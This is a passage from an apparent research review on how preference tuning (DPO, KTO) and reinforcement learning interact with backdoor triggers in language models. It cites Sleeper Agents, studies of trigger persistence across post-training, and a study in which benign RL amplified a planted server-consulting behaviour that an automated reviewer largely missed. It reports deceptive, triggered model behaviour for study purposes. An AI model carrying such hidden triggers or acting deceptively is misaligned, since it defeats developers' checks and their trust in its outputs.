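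DPO and KTO did better than SFT on the maths problems, but SFT did better on most of the questions about documents. Shuieh and colleagues suggest that comparing right and wrong solutions helps with arithmetic, and that reproducing a full answer helps a model attend to a long document.

DPO's accuracy changed least as the shortcut spread through the data. This could mean that DPO is robust to the shortcut, or that the DPO models trained too little to learn much of either the shortcut or the task. The DPO runs used about a seventh of SFT's learning rate and made one pass through the data instead of three. DPO's accuracy on the document questions stayed between 28% and 31% in every version of the data, which fits both explanations equally well.

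The two rows with an extra word are the closest test of the derivation, but they don't settle it. Accuracy barely changed under any method, but a model can add an unnecessary word to every reply and still answer correctly. Counting how often the trained models produced the word would have shown whether they learned it from DPO.

### Whether later training removes a trigger

Preference tuning may also act on a trigger that is already in the model. The concern that later training leaves such triggers in place goes back at least to *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave deceptively and reported that the behaviour persisted through safety training. Anthropic followed up with probes for models that insert security flaws.

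Newer studies of complete training pipelines had similar results. Hu and colleagues found that a trigger learned in pretraining can still work after clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and that DPO barely changed its activation rate. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean SFT reduced the activation rate more than any other stage, but some of the behaviour remained after reinforcement learning. Like the clean SFT loss, the DPO loss doesn't directly penalise the response to a trigger if no training prompt contains that trigger.

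Reinforcement learning can even strengthen a planted behaviour. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, the paper that compared nine trigger phrases, planted a weak tendency to consult an outside server, seen in at most 0.2% of replies. After ordinary reinforcement learning on clean data, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 consulted the server on 40–98% of prompts like those in training and on 13–30% of prompts from other sources. The server supplied good answers, so replies that used it earned higher rewards, and training made them more common.

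When the researchers tied the behaviour to a trigger, it mostly remained conditional on that trigger after reinforcement learning. On new prompts with the trigger, the rate of the behaviour rose from about 1% to 30% in Qwen3 and from near zero to 73% in Claude Haiku 4.5. Without the trigger, the rate stayed at zero in Qwen3 and at about 7% in Claude Haiku 4.5.

The amplification has a lower limit. The same 600 steps of training had no such effect on a more weakly planted version. This form of reinforcement learning compares several replies to the same prompt and favours those with above-average rewards, so it cannot reinforce a behaviour that appears in none of them. A behaviour with a 0.1% chance of appearing in each reply may or may not appear often enough to be reinforced.

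The same limit makes the problem easy to miss. In one run, Qwen3 showed none of the behaviour for the first 144 steps but showed it almost every time by step 300. Its accuracy on new questions also rose, from about 10% to 30%, which a developer would normally welcome. A developer who checked the model only before reinforcement learning, or only by its scores, would have missed the change. An automated reviewer read a sample of the transcripts, but only one of the 22 replies it flagged contained the behaviour.

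DPO might amplify a behaviour in a similar way, depending on which model generates the replies. Rafailov and colleagues describe the standard procedure as sampling both replies from the model about to be trained. If that model has a planted behaviour that makes its replies look better, people will tend to choose the replies that contain it, and DPO will then make such replies more likely. If the pairs come from other models, as they often do, the behaviour will probably be absent from both replies. Hu and colleagues show that DPO does not always amplify a triggered behaviour, but the behaviour they studied was a harmful action that nobody would have preferred.

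### Direct tests and analogies with SFT

Much of the evidence about triggers in earlier sections comes from SFT or pretraining, and applies to preference tuning only by analogy. The table groups the claims by type of evidence.

| Claim about preference tuning | Basis |
|---|---|
| DPO has no direct effect on an opening that both replies share | Derivation from the loss |
| An opening found only in chosen replies can lower the loss by itself | Derivation from the loss |
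| DPO can make a model's answer scores depend on an annotation | Direct test on one model (Jia and Wu) |
| DPO can confine a behaviour to a context | Direct test on two small models (Szablewski and colleagues) |
| The first half of a reply carries most of what DPO learns | Direct test, but of general quality, not of triggers |
| Clean DPO can leave an existing trigger intact | Direct test (Hu and colleagues) |
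| Dependence rises steeply once an annotation is nearly always right | Analogy with SFT |
| A small, roughly constant number of examples can create a trigger | Analogy with pretraining and SFT |
| Clean examples can strengthen a trigger | Analogy with SFT |
| Constant template text can become a trigger | Analogy with SFT |

Some of these analogies are more reliable than others. A rejected reply shows the model which reply is worse, but not which part of the prompt makes it worse. The ambiguity behind template triggers and homeopathic learning therefore exists under DPO too, and clean pairs could resolve it as clean examples do under SFT.

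The analogy is weaker for reliability. Under SFT, an annotation on a wrong option only fails to help the model predict the correct letter. Under DPO, the marked letter may also be the rejected reply, and training then directly lowers its probability. Fewer wrong annotations might therefore be enough to weaken the model's dependence on them. But a small β can turn a modest imbalance between chosen and rejected replies into a strong tendency, so dependence would appear at lower reliability. Repeating Jia and Wu's reliability sweep with DPO, at several values of β and with written answers instead of letter scores, would show which effect is larger.
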